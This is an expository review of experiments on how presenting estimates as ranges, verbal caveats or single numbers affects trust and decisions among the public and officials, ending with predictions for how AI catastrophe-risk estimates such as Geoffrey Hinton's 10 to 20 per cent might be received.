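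Replacing the range with words would leave a similar gap between what is meant and what readers understand. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which the typical reader put it at roughly 65–75%. Interpretations varied widely, and the differences were associated with readers' prior beliefs about climate change.

### When the evidence fits a reader's beliefs

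Prior beliefs can also affect whether admitting uncertainty raises or lowers trust. Dries and colleagues predicted that it would lower trust among people whose beliefs fit the evidence and raise trust among people whose beliefs conflicted with the evidence. They tested this on 601 Americans in September 2023 and another 1,001 in January 2024, recruiting participants so that opposing views were well represented.

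In the first experiment, participants rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute reporting either a link or no link between the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. In the second, participants rated whether they thought extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900, then read a statement, also from an unnamed scientific institute, reporting either an increase or no increase in hurricanes. Half the statements added, in words, that the finding was uncertain and why.

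Because the researchers used both versions of the evidence, they could separate what a person believed from whether the evidence agreed with it. Someone who doubts that weather has become more extreme disagrees with a report of more hurricanes but agrees with a report of no increase.

The table shows how much admitting uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, calculated from the published regression coefficients. "Poor fit" and "good fit" describe readers one standard deviation below and above the average match between belief and evidence.

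| Outcome | Poor fit | Average fit | Good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the information | +0.31 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Vaccines: trust in the source | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the information | +0.42 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the source | +0.53 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

The two reactions largely cancel out on average, but they bring people's ratings closer together. In the vaccine experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in fit went with a rise in trust in the information of 0.58 when the institute admitted no uncertainty and about 0.24 when it admitted some. In the hurricane experiment, the rise was 0.50 without admitted uncertainty and about 0.10 with it.

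Admitting uncertainty seems to affect trust partly by making evidence look less opposed to a reader's views. In the hurricane experiment, when the institute admitted uncertainty, people who disagreed with the evidence thought it closer to their own opinion, while people who agreed with it thought it further away. This fits the explanation Dries and colleagues proposed, but the change in perceived agreement might accompany the change in trust without causing it.

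In the vaccine experiment, the pattern appeared when the institute reported no link but not when it reported one, possibly because fewer people with extreme views happened to be in the second group. In the larger hurricane experiment, it appeared with both versions of the evidence and was stronger among people who doubted that extreme weather had increased.

When the institute said there was no link with Bell's palsy but admitted uncertainty, people who doubted vaccine safety trusted the statement more but were no more likely to believe it. People who considered vaccines safe trusted the uncertain statement less but became more inclined to think there was a link, apparently because they accepted that there was some uncertainty. Dries and colleagues treat the findings on belief cautiously because some participants may have thought the question was checking whether they had read the text.

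These experiments used words, and numerical ranges may produce weaker reactions. Dries and colleagues describe two studies by Joslyn and co-authors that offer some evidence on numbers. In one, Republicans had more favourable attitudes to climate scientists after reading projections with a 90% prediction interval than after reading a single average. In the other, projections that expressed uncertainty slightly increased trust among people who did not believe that global temperatures were rising, and made no difference among those who did. Both studies found a gain among sceptics with no matching loss among believers.

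### Why views on immigration made no difference

The British migration experiment seems to contradict this, because van der Bles and colleagues found that people hostile to immigration reacted to the range and the caveat much as others did.

One difference is that the immigration study measured people's attitudes to immigration, not their beliefs about how many people arrived. Its news text said that net migration from the EU was the lowest since 2013 but was still adding to the population, so someone hostile to immigration could have found it reassuring or alarming. Dries and colleagues compared a belief with evidence that clearly supported or contradicted it.

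The British text also divided readers less, so there was less disagreement for a statement of uncertainty to reduce. Attitudes to immigration accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust in the number, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between readers hostile to immigration and readers favourable to it. If the caveat had shrunk that gap by the same proportion as in the vaccine experiment, the change would have been about 0.2 standard deviations. With around 105 people on each side for each wording, the standard error of that change is also about 0.2, so a comparison of two wordings would probably not have detected it.

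Finally, the British sample was matched to the population, while Dries and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with strong views. They detected no effect on readers whose beliefs neither clearly fitted nor clearly conflicted with the evidence, and an ordinary sample may contain more such readers.

The two sets of findings can therefore both be right. A range on a moderately divisive statistic may affect both sides in the same way, while admitting doubt about a claim may affect people who already accept it and people who already reject it in opposite ways. There is good evidence for the second pattern when the uncertainty is expressed in words, but little when it is expressed as a range. A direct test would give people with opposing beliefs the same contested estimate, with and without a range.

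### Tolerance for uncertainty

Some people may welcome or dislike uncertainty regardless of the topic. Dries and colleagues describe a study by Ratcliff and Wicke (2023) in which mentioning scientific uncertainty in a news story made the story and its scientific source more credible to people who preferred to hear about uncertainty, but less credible to people with little interest in hearing about it. Another study found that conflicting information about breast cancer screening lowered scientists' credibility only among people who knew little about research.

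In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) had Americans read journalism about brain imaging, a topic that is not very politicized. The journalism portrayed the field either as full of uncertainty or as close to reading minds. Among participants with high science literacy, trust in the writer seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance for it. A knowledgeable reader who is comfortable with doubt may therefore distrust a confident account that would satisfy someone else.

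That result did not come from a planned test, so it needs repeating. The confident version also made a spectacular claim, so readers who disliked it may have been reacting to the idea of mind-reading rather than the lack of caveats. An equivalent test for the dam would compare "10%" with "10% (between 2% and 30%)" and change nothing else.

Tolerance of uncertainty and agreement with the evidence are different explanations, but both could apply to the same person. A resident might like experts to admit doubt in general, but trust them less when they express doubt about something she firmly believes. Earlier studies found no differences by ideology, worldview or deference to science.

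### Who dismisses a ranged estimate

Officials may worry that people will use a range as an excuse to ignore the risk. The people most likely to do this already think the risk is small, but many of them would also have rejected a single figure. In both experiments by Dries and colleagues, people who disagreed with the evidence trusted a statement less when it admitted no uncertainty, and their trust was then the lowest of any group.

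The people who lost trust had mostly agreed with the evidence already, and they did not become hostile. Readers whose views fit the evidence well still trusted the uncertain statement more than readers whose views fit it poorly, by about 0.5 standard deviations in the vaccine experiment and about 0.2 in the hurricane experiment.

A range may still weaken an estimate's influence on people who would have accepted a single number. Suppose a resident thinks the dam has a 3% chance of failing. If the engineers report "10%", she must either revise her view or disagree with them. If they report "between 2% and 30%", she can keep her 3% and believe the engineers support it, much as some people in the COVID-19 deaths study seem to have done.

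Whether the range does harm here depends on how she would have responded to the 10% figure alone. If she would have accepted it, the range has led her to believe 3% instead. If she would have dismissed it as scaremongering, she would believe 3% either way, but after seeing the range she thinks better of the engineers and may listen to their next report. In wording experiments, each person sees only one version, so researchers cannot tell which group a given person belongs to. They could come closer by first asking people for their own estimate and their opinion of the engineers, then comparing similar people who read different versions.

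A single number may not limit what readers believe as much as this example implies. In Johnson and Slovic's first Oregon experiment, 58.5% of people who read a story with a single risk estimate, and noticed that it gave an estimate, said it gave a range. This group had only about 50 people, and the story also mentioned the general risk of cancer, which may have confused them. But some readers evidently treat even a plain "10%" as approximate, and must then guess the limits as well as the most likely value.

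## How officials and policymakers respond

Officials make decisions that residents can't make themselves, such as whether to repair a dam. But most of the experiments described so far used students or members of the public. Officials read estimates as part of their job, must defend how they use them, and often hold a view before they see an estimate. Some of their advisers leave out ranges because they think leaders want one number.

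### Whether leaders want one number

The economist Charles Manski, who calls exact policy forecasts based on weak evidence "incredible certitude," retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson. When an economist gave Johnson a forecast as a range, Johnson supposedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." President Obama's complaint about the bin Laden estimates is better documented, but his advisers had given him conflicting figures, so we can infer little from it about how he would have received one agreed range with a best estimate.

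A leader may ask for one number without objecting to a range, because a decision such as whether to repair a dam has to rest on a single number. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a statement of confidence helps most when it shows how much new information might change that number. An official who followed their advice would ask for the best estimate and the chances of improving it, and would still want to hear about uncertainty.

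Officials seem to want evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of programme evaluations and revised their beliefs after learning them. These findings don't show whether the officials preferred results with or without a range.

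A direct test of the claim would require offering officials the same estimate in both formats and recording which they chose and how they used it. None of the experiments below does this, so the claim still rests mainly on anecdotes. The experiments do show how officials react to numbers, wide intervals and unknown odds.

### Numbers instead of words

National security analysts often describe an outcome as "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage, partly because they fear that a precise figure would bias readers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern in survey experiments with 407 national security officials. Numerical probabilities made officials less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

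A number may make the chance of failure harder to ignore. An official who reads that a raid has a 60% chance of success can see that it has a 40% chance of failure, whereas "likely" might suggest near-certainty. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against the worry that precise figures make leaders reckless.

Officials were less cautious after reading a word such as "likely" than after reading a number, which a simple account based on ambiguity aversion doesn't easily explain. Such a word covers many probabilities, so officials who dislike unknown odds should have been more cautious after reading it. However, they may have taken the words to mean higher probabilities than the numbers the words replaced, and a word doesn't state its limits as "between 50% and 70%" does. The experiments compared numbers with words, so they can't show how officials would have responded to a numerical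 range.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that estimating probabilities in numbers instead of words made officials more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

### Attention to the width of an interval

A range can influence an official only if she takes its width into account. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined this with 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops or headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or "policy practitioners" (staff of the banks and other aid agencies).

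Participants spread probability across the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then saw the results of two invented studies and did it again. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person moved towards the studies, which is the same idea as the weight of advice, and compared it with the ideal weight:

ideal weight = variance of the first belief / (variance of the first belief + variance of the study result).

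Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a study reports 4 points. If the study's standard error is also 1 point, the ideal weight on the study is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so she should move to 3. If the standard error is 2 points, the confidence interval is twice as wide and the variance (the standard error squared) is 4. The ideal weight is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so she should move only to 2.4. An official who moves to 2.8 in the first case and 2.6 in the second has noticed the width but reacted too little to it.

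Vivalt and Coville conclude that their participants gave too much weight to studies with wide intervals relative to studies with narrow ones, but the evidence is mixed. Only one of their three tests found a significant effect, an excess weight of about 0.12. A second found an effect in the same direction that could easily have been due to chance, and the third found a slight effect in the opposite direction. The data were also noisy, since only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1.

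A separate calculation suggests that the typical participant treated the studies as more precise than their intervals implied. Participants could do this and still distinguish wide intervals from narrow ones, so the calculation is better evidence that they trusted noisy results too much than that they ignored interval width.

Participants took the width of the intervals into account when they had to allocate money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide real funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choices. Everyone saw real evaluation results, but the intervals for cash transfers extended either 2 or 5 points on each side of the estimates. People who saw the wider intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money. Raising the estimated effects by 1 point increased the share by 7.1 percentage points,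 so the wider intervals reduced the share slightly more than a 1-point drop in the estimated effects would have.

Those who saw wide intervals also gave 5.7 percentage points more to research, although this increase was not significant in every version of the analysis. Spending more on research is a sensible reaction to a less certain estimate. But the experiment concerned a programme's benefits. An official who sees a wide range for a risk might spend less on prevention because the evidence looks weak, or more because the risk might be large.

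In Vivalt and Coville's study, participants seemed to give an estimate more weight when they saw more detail about the distribution. In a warm-up question about temperatures, adding a confidence interval to a bare estimate barely changed how far participants moved their answers. Adding the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the distribution, seemed to raise the weight they gave the information by a further 0.07 or 0.08. Vivalt and Coville don't claim that the extra movement improved people's answers.

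They also ran a follow-up with 877 online workers, to find out how people value precision. Participants could pay in tokens for the results of a study that would help them win a bonus:

| Precision of the study | Ideal price | Price offered after seeing a 95% interval | Price offered after seeing the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 39.8 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Lowest | 4.9 | 17.4 | 14.6 |

People paid too little for precise results and too much for imprecise ones, though the error was smaller when the sample size conveyed the precision. They offered 24.0 tokens for the most precise study when it came with a 99% interval and 22.4 when it came with a 95% interval, although both intervals described the same result. Some readers apparently take a higher percentage as a sign of quality. An agency could therefore make a risk estimate look more reliable to such readers by quoting a 99% interval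 instead of a 95% one.

### Climate negotiators and model forecasts

At the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues surveyed 217 policymakers who use ranged forecasts in their work (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations. A comparison group of 140 MBA students had trained to represent countries in a simulated climate negotiation.

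Participants first gave the chances that by 2100 the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the other participants' answers. Participants then saw what the major climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions and gave their probabilities for that path.

Every participant saw the mean forecast and a box containing 90% of the models' predictions. One group saw only these, another also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model. Because all three formats gave a range with a central estimate, the experiment could not show whether policymakers would have preferred the mean alone or made better use of it.

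The policymakers changed their answers cautiously. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but on average their answers remained closer to their first beliefs than to the models' forecasts. Among the students, 25% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and the group as a whole moved further towards them than the policymakers did.

According to Bosetti and colleagues, the rational response for anyone without special knowledge of climate models is to adopt the forecasts. That standard may be too strict. The box showed only how far the models differed, so policymakers who allowed for an error shared by all the models would reasonably have spread their probabilities more widely. Some may also have doubted that the world would follow the emissions path in the question and answered accordingly.

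The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students, with medians of 5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers, but among negotiators this distance was unrelated to confidence. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have hesitated to depart from their countries' official positions. If so, a negotiator could understand a range and still not adopt it.

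Policymakers' estimates were closer to the forecasts when the graph showed a dot for every model, except for warming above 4°C. They rated all three formats equally credible, at about 4.6 out of 7, and found the most detailed one marginally more informative than the plain box. Like the interquartile range in the temperature question, the dots show where the values cluster. Both results suggest that officials can handle more than a single number. The format made no significant difference to the students, so testing the graphs only on them would not have revealed the benefit to policymakers.

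### Unknown odds and disputed odds

At the same conference, Berger and Bosetti ran a version of Ellsberg's urn experiment with 80 people from 49 countries, reported in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* The term "policymakers" describes the sample only loosely, since 43 were negotiators and the others included representatives of campaign groups, researchers and a few people from business.

Each person could bet on red or black, and would win €50 if the right colour came up and the researchers had picked that person for payment. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Berger and Bosetti asked participants to compare it with three others:

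| Alternative to the urn with 50 red and 50 black | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mixture | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

Among those with a preference, nearly four times as many chose the urn with a known mixture as the one with an unknown mixture. They reacted similarly, but slightly less strongly, to the urn whose mixture experts disputed, so these policymakers showed no sign of disliking disagreement more than simply not knowing. Of the 46 people who avoided the unknown mixture, 34 also avoided the disputed one.

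The bet in Berger and Bosetti's study offered a gain with a likelihood of about one half. In the experiments by Kocher and colleagues, only this kind of bet produced clear ambiguity aversion in the group as a whole. Berger and Bosetti's result is therefore good evidence that policymakers share this aversion, but weak evidence about how they would treat an unlikely disaster.

We may learn more about how officials read ranges from the coin toss. It gives either colour a 50% chance, as the 50–50 urn does, but participants have to average two possibilities to see this. An owner does the same when he turns an equal chance of 2% or 20% into 11%. Only 35% of the negotiators were indifferent between the two urns, against 70% of the other delegates. Indifference was also much more common among participants from OECD countries, which are mostly rich (74%, against 28% of those from elsewhere), and among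 those who had handled the climate forecasts more accurately. These groups overlap, so the cause is uncertain. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that officials will work out the average.

In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (2010), Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic gave participants mock intelligence forecasts containing a narrative and a numerical probability or range. They call the participants "decisionmakers", but the term describes their role in the exercise and doesn't establish that any of them held office. In one of the three studies, participants considered a range more useful for making a decision when the probability was high, and a single number more useful when it was low. Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that people are not necessarily averse to ambiguity in forecasts. If officials shared the preference for single numbers at low probabilities,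 they would prefer them for the kind of unlikely disaster where experts find an exact figure hardest to justify.

### How sure officials are of their own judgements

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four colleges for national security professionals. The participants came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

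When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time, and when they gave it 10%, it was true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average squared error was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Nearly all (96%) would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

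Friedman asked some officials to answer in words, and they were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. With numerical answers, statements given a 90% chance were false 43% of the time, and statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The lower error rates for verbal answers fit the 2017 finding that numbers magnify overconfidence. Officials may also have kept such strong phrases for the statements they knew most about.

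These results measure how officials judge uncertainty for themselves, not how they read someone else's estimate. Overconfidence could still reduce the influence of any estimate they receive. In the enrolment example, suppose the official's knowledge justifies a standard deviation of 2 points for her first belief, but she is as confident as if it were 1 point. A study with a standard error of 2 points should get a weight of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, but she gives it only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Making the study's interval clearer would not correct this, because she read it correctly and misjudged only the uncertainty in her own belief.

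Friedman advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as having a chance closer to 40% than to 10%, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. This would be a mistake with the dam, because the correction is based on quick answers to survey questions, while the engineers' 10% comes from an inspection. An owner who raised that estimate towards 40% would repair dams that did not need it. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence office that were underconfident, so an organisation's written estimates can evidently be underconfident even when its staff's intuitions are overconfident.

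Friedman reduced overconfidence in a random group of officials by showing them two minutes' worth of material on how earlier participants had done. Their average error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 among officials who had not seen it, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. He did not test whether the material also made them more willing to accept other people's estimates or quicker to notice a wide range.

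### Officials compared with other people

Some of these experiments gave the same task to people who were not officials.

| Measure | Officials | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred known to unknown odds (Berger and Bosetti) | 58% | 70% of 189 students |
| Preferred known odds to those disputed by experts (Berger and Bosetti) | 51% | 62% of the same students |
| Adopted climate forecasts almost exactly (Bosetti and colleagues) | 19% | 25% of 140 MBA students |
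| Overconfidence about world affairs (Friedman) | Statements given 90% were true 57% of the time | Similar among 775 online respondents |
| Neglect of interval width (Vivalt and Coville) | Significant in one of three tests, for policymakers, practitioners and researchers together | No significant difference between policymakers and online workers |

The differences are mostly modest, and some may reflect the experiments' design. Berger and Bosetti offered the students a smaller prize but a better chance of receiving it, and two-thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville's sample included only about 84 policymakers, so their study could have missed a real difference in attention to width.

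Officials stand out more for how strongly they hold their initial beliefs. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study expected development programmes to work better than the researchers did, and were more confident, although they knew less about the programmes. They still revised their beliefs towards new evidence about as much as online workers did, whereas the climate policymakers revised theirs less than the MBA students did. This may be because the enrolment studies were invented, while the climate forecasts concerned a question that many participants had worked on for years and on which their governments had taken positions.

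Experienced professionals sometimes use imprecise estimates sensibly. In experiments described earlier, insurers raised their prices for a risk given as a range by about as much as simple averaging would justify, and National War College participants responded appropriately when analysts explained what they meant by confidence.

The best-supported finding about the public is that a range slightly lowers trust in a number but barely affects trust in its source. None of these studies measured officials' trust with and without a range. The similarities in the table make it reasonable to expect a small effect among officials too, but officials might react differently to an estimate that threatens their budget or policy.

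### Between the report and the decision

In all of these experiments, participants read the estimate themselves. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. A minister might therefore never see the engineers' range. As a hypothetical example, if three people in turn summarised a report and each kept the range four times out of five, it would reach the minister only about half the time. The experiments did not measure the actual rate, but researchers could do so by asking officials to summarise a report for a superior and counting how many kept the range.

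Dropping the range from an estimate can change the decision. In the earlier example, where the right figure was equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 30%, a £12 million repair was justified at the average of 14% but not at the middle figure of 10%. If an aide shortens "10% (between 2% and 30%)" to "10%", the minister will not repair the dam. If the engineers had used 14% as their headline figure, dropping the range would not have changed that decision.

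The minister would still have missed a better option, which was to order a survey before deciding. If a survey could reveal which of the three figures was right, she would need to repair the dam only if it was 30%, and her average cost would fall from £12 million to £8 million. But she has no reason to order one if she thinks the figure is settled. Engineers who expect an aide to cut their report to one line could write "about 14%, and a survey could change this substantially".

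Participants also had only a prize or a bonus at stake, while a real official may have to explain a disaster to an inquiry. In Dieckmann and colleagues' studies, forecasters who gave a range were blamed less, which could make forecasters keener on ranges than the people they advise. If the dam fails after the engineers reported "10%", a minister who chose not to repair it can say that she relied on their figure. If they reported "between 2% and 30%", her critics can ask why she ignored the 30%. She might ask for one number to protect herself, whatever she thinks of ranges. Another minister might welcome a wide range because it lets him defend either choice.

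Officials also usually decide in groups. Friedman notes that discussion sometimes corrects individual errors but can make them worse, especially when members already think alike. A committee might combine its members' readings of a range into a sensible average, or adopt whichever end its most senior member mentions first.

Outside the committee, many people may hear only one end of the range. An opponent of the repair could accurately say that engineers put the risk "as low as 2%", and a supporter that they put it "as high as 30%". An official who expects this has a practical reason to publish a single figure, although opponents can attack that too, by calling it a guess or finding an engineer who disagrees.

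Wording experiments don't test the effects of selective quotation, because each participant reads the whole sentence once, from one source. A more realistic test would give one group the engineers' point estimate and another group their range, then show both groups a politician's selective account of the estimate. Researchers could also add to the range a warning from the engineers against quoting either limit alone, and test whether the warning still affects participants after they read the politician's account.

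## What the findings predict for AI risk estimates

Legislators and their staff now hear estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and some of those estimates are ranges. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the format of such an estimate, either for the public or for officials. Predictions about how people will react have to come from experiments on other subjects, such as unemployment, vaccines and pollution, and from a few closely related studies of AI messages.

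### The nearest tests

The closest evidence is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Two people who had written up arguments about AI risk for AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

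The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. A reader commenting on the poll suggested that this was because the text put the experts' figure at about 5%, while participants' first answers had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to become less worried.

This is only a plausible reading, because each argument had about 45 readers in the main round and the answers were noisy. A control argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third in how compelling people found it. People also gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included "<1%" and "1–5%", than when they used a slider or a text box.

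If the comment is right, the same number can alarm one audience and reassure another. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard University put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average beforehand. That self-selected audience might have found an estimate of 10% to 20% reassuring.

Other experiments varied the subject of a message instead of a probability. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the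 weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. A warning about extinction can raise concern about it and still do less to mobilise people than a warning about jobs.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus made people think that experts agreed more, which indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages were about AI's benefits, so the result shows only that perceived agreement can affect opinions about AI.

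At least one relevant experiment has involved officials. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that narratives about AI persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did. They tested ways of framing AI, not ways of stating a probability, but their result suggests that the number may not be the most important part of a briefing.

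### How estimates reach policymakers

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are central values, with no range or statement of confidence. If every researcher were equally credible, the mean, which is about three times the median, would be the better basis for a decision.

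Some researchers reject the questions these surveys ask. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let nearly 4,000 researchers name their own concerns, and most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about other things.

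*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) uses another format for catastrophic risk, the share of people whose estimates meet a threshold. In its survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. This figure gives no central estimate of the risk, no range and no confidence level. For the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the report does give a central estimate with a confidence statement. The median respondent's best guess was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would come by 2040.

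Advocates also use numerical estimates. A *Cheat Sheet* for people meeting legislators about AI suggests mentioning a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It gives no central value and does not comment on the evidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a single figure from him, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

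AI risk estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for other senators. Axios notes that "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside interpret it as they would a 10% risk for an aircraft.

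### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

The best-known range comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. In 2023 he put the risk at about 10%. By the end of 2024 he had raised this to "10% to 20%" for human extinction within thirty years, according to NDTV's *"10-20% Chance...": 'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

Hinton's later statements leave it unclear whether he has revised his range. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may come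 in ten or less. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would become 27% over thirty, which is above his range. The 10% estimate would be consistent with the range if most of the danger fell in the first decade.

In an October interview with the Guardian, he repeated his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction in the next few decades. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he calls the range more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate.

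In a 2024 video, Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that 10% to 20% seemed plausible once he took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. Someone who reads the 10% to 20% range as one expert's uncertainty would therefore misunderstand it.

News outlets have already reduced the range to a single number, in one case the upper figure and in another the lower. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* gives the full range in its text, but the line under the headline gives only 20%. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) refers to "a 10% or greater risk". Brevity could explain both choices without a political motive, since one number fits a short sentence better than two.

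### One estimate in five formats

Suppose a briefing tells officials that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next few decades at one of the figures below. The table predicts how each format would change an average reader's response compared with a plain "15%", which is the midpoint of his range, not a figure he has proposed. It gives standardised differences where there is a basis for a number.

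"Analogous" means experiments on other topics measured the same response to a similar format. "Speculative" means the prediction is inferred from experiments that measured something else. None of the predictions has direct evidence.

| Format | Trust in the number | Trust in the source | Precaution | Perceived disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15%" | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
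| "15% (between 10% and 20%)" | Falls by 0.1 to 0.15 (analogous) | Hardly changes (analogous) | Hardly changes (speculative) | Rises slightly, if at all (speculative) |
| "between 10% and 20%" | Falls by 0.3 to 0.4 (analogous, one experiment) | Unchanged or slightly lower (analogous, conflicting results) | Hardly changes, though worry may rise (speculative) | Rises slightly (speculative) |
| "15%, low confidence" | Falls by 0.2 to 0.3 (analogous) | Hardly changes (speculative) | Falls slightly (speculative) | Rises slightly (speculative) |
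| "15%, though this figure is uncertain" | Falls by 0.2 to 0.55 (analogous) | Falls by 0.1 to 0.2 (analogous) | Hardly changes (speculative) | Rises slightly (speculative) |

The predictions for trust are mostly taken from the average results for British and international readers. For "low confidence", the COVID-19 fatality experiments measured trust in the number but not in the source. The column on disagreement is guesswork, because no experiment has asked readers of an unexplained range how far the experts agree. The effect is probably small for Hinton's estimate, since many readers already know from the public dispute over it that experts disagree.

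The format should make little difference to precaution, because both ends of the range justify much the same action. An official who would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction has to object to a risk of 10%, 15% or 20%. Many officials may have limits that low. In the national security survey, 61% thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, but only 40% put that risk at 5% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the risk below 5% and still thought it had reached their limit.

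A reader's own estimate could matter more than the format, because in the COVID-19 forecasting study an interval made advice more persuasive only to people whose own guess lay outside it. The median American in the AI Impacts poll estimated 11%. Someone with that estimate has more reason to change it after reading "15%" than after reading "between 10% and 20%", which already includes 11%.

Most of the national security respondents apparently started with estimates below 5%, outside Hinton's range. Adding the range could therefore make his estimate influence officials more and the public less. This is speculative because the forecasting study paid people for accuracy, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction.

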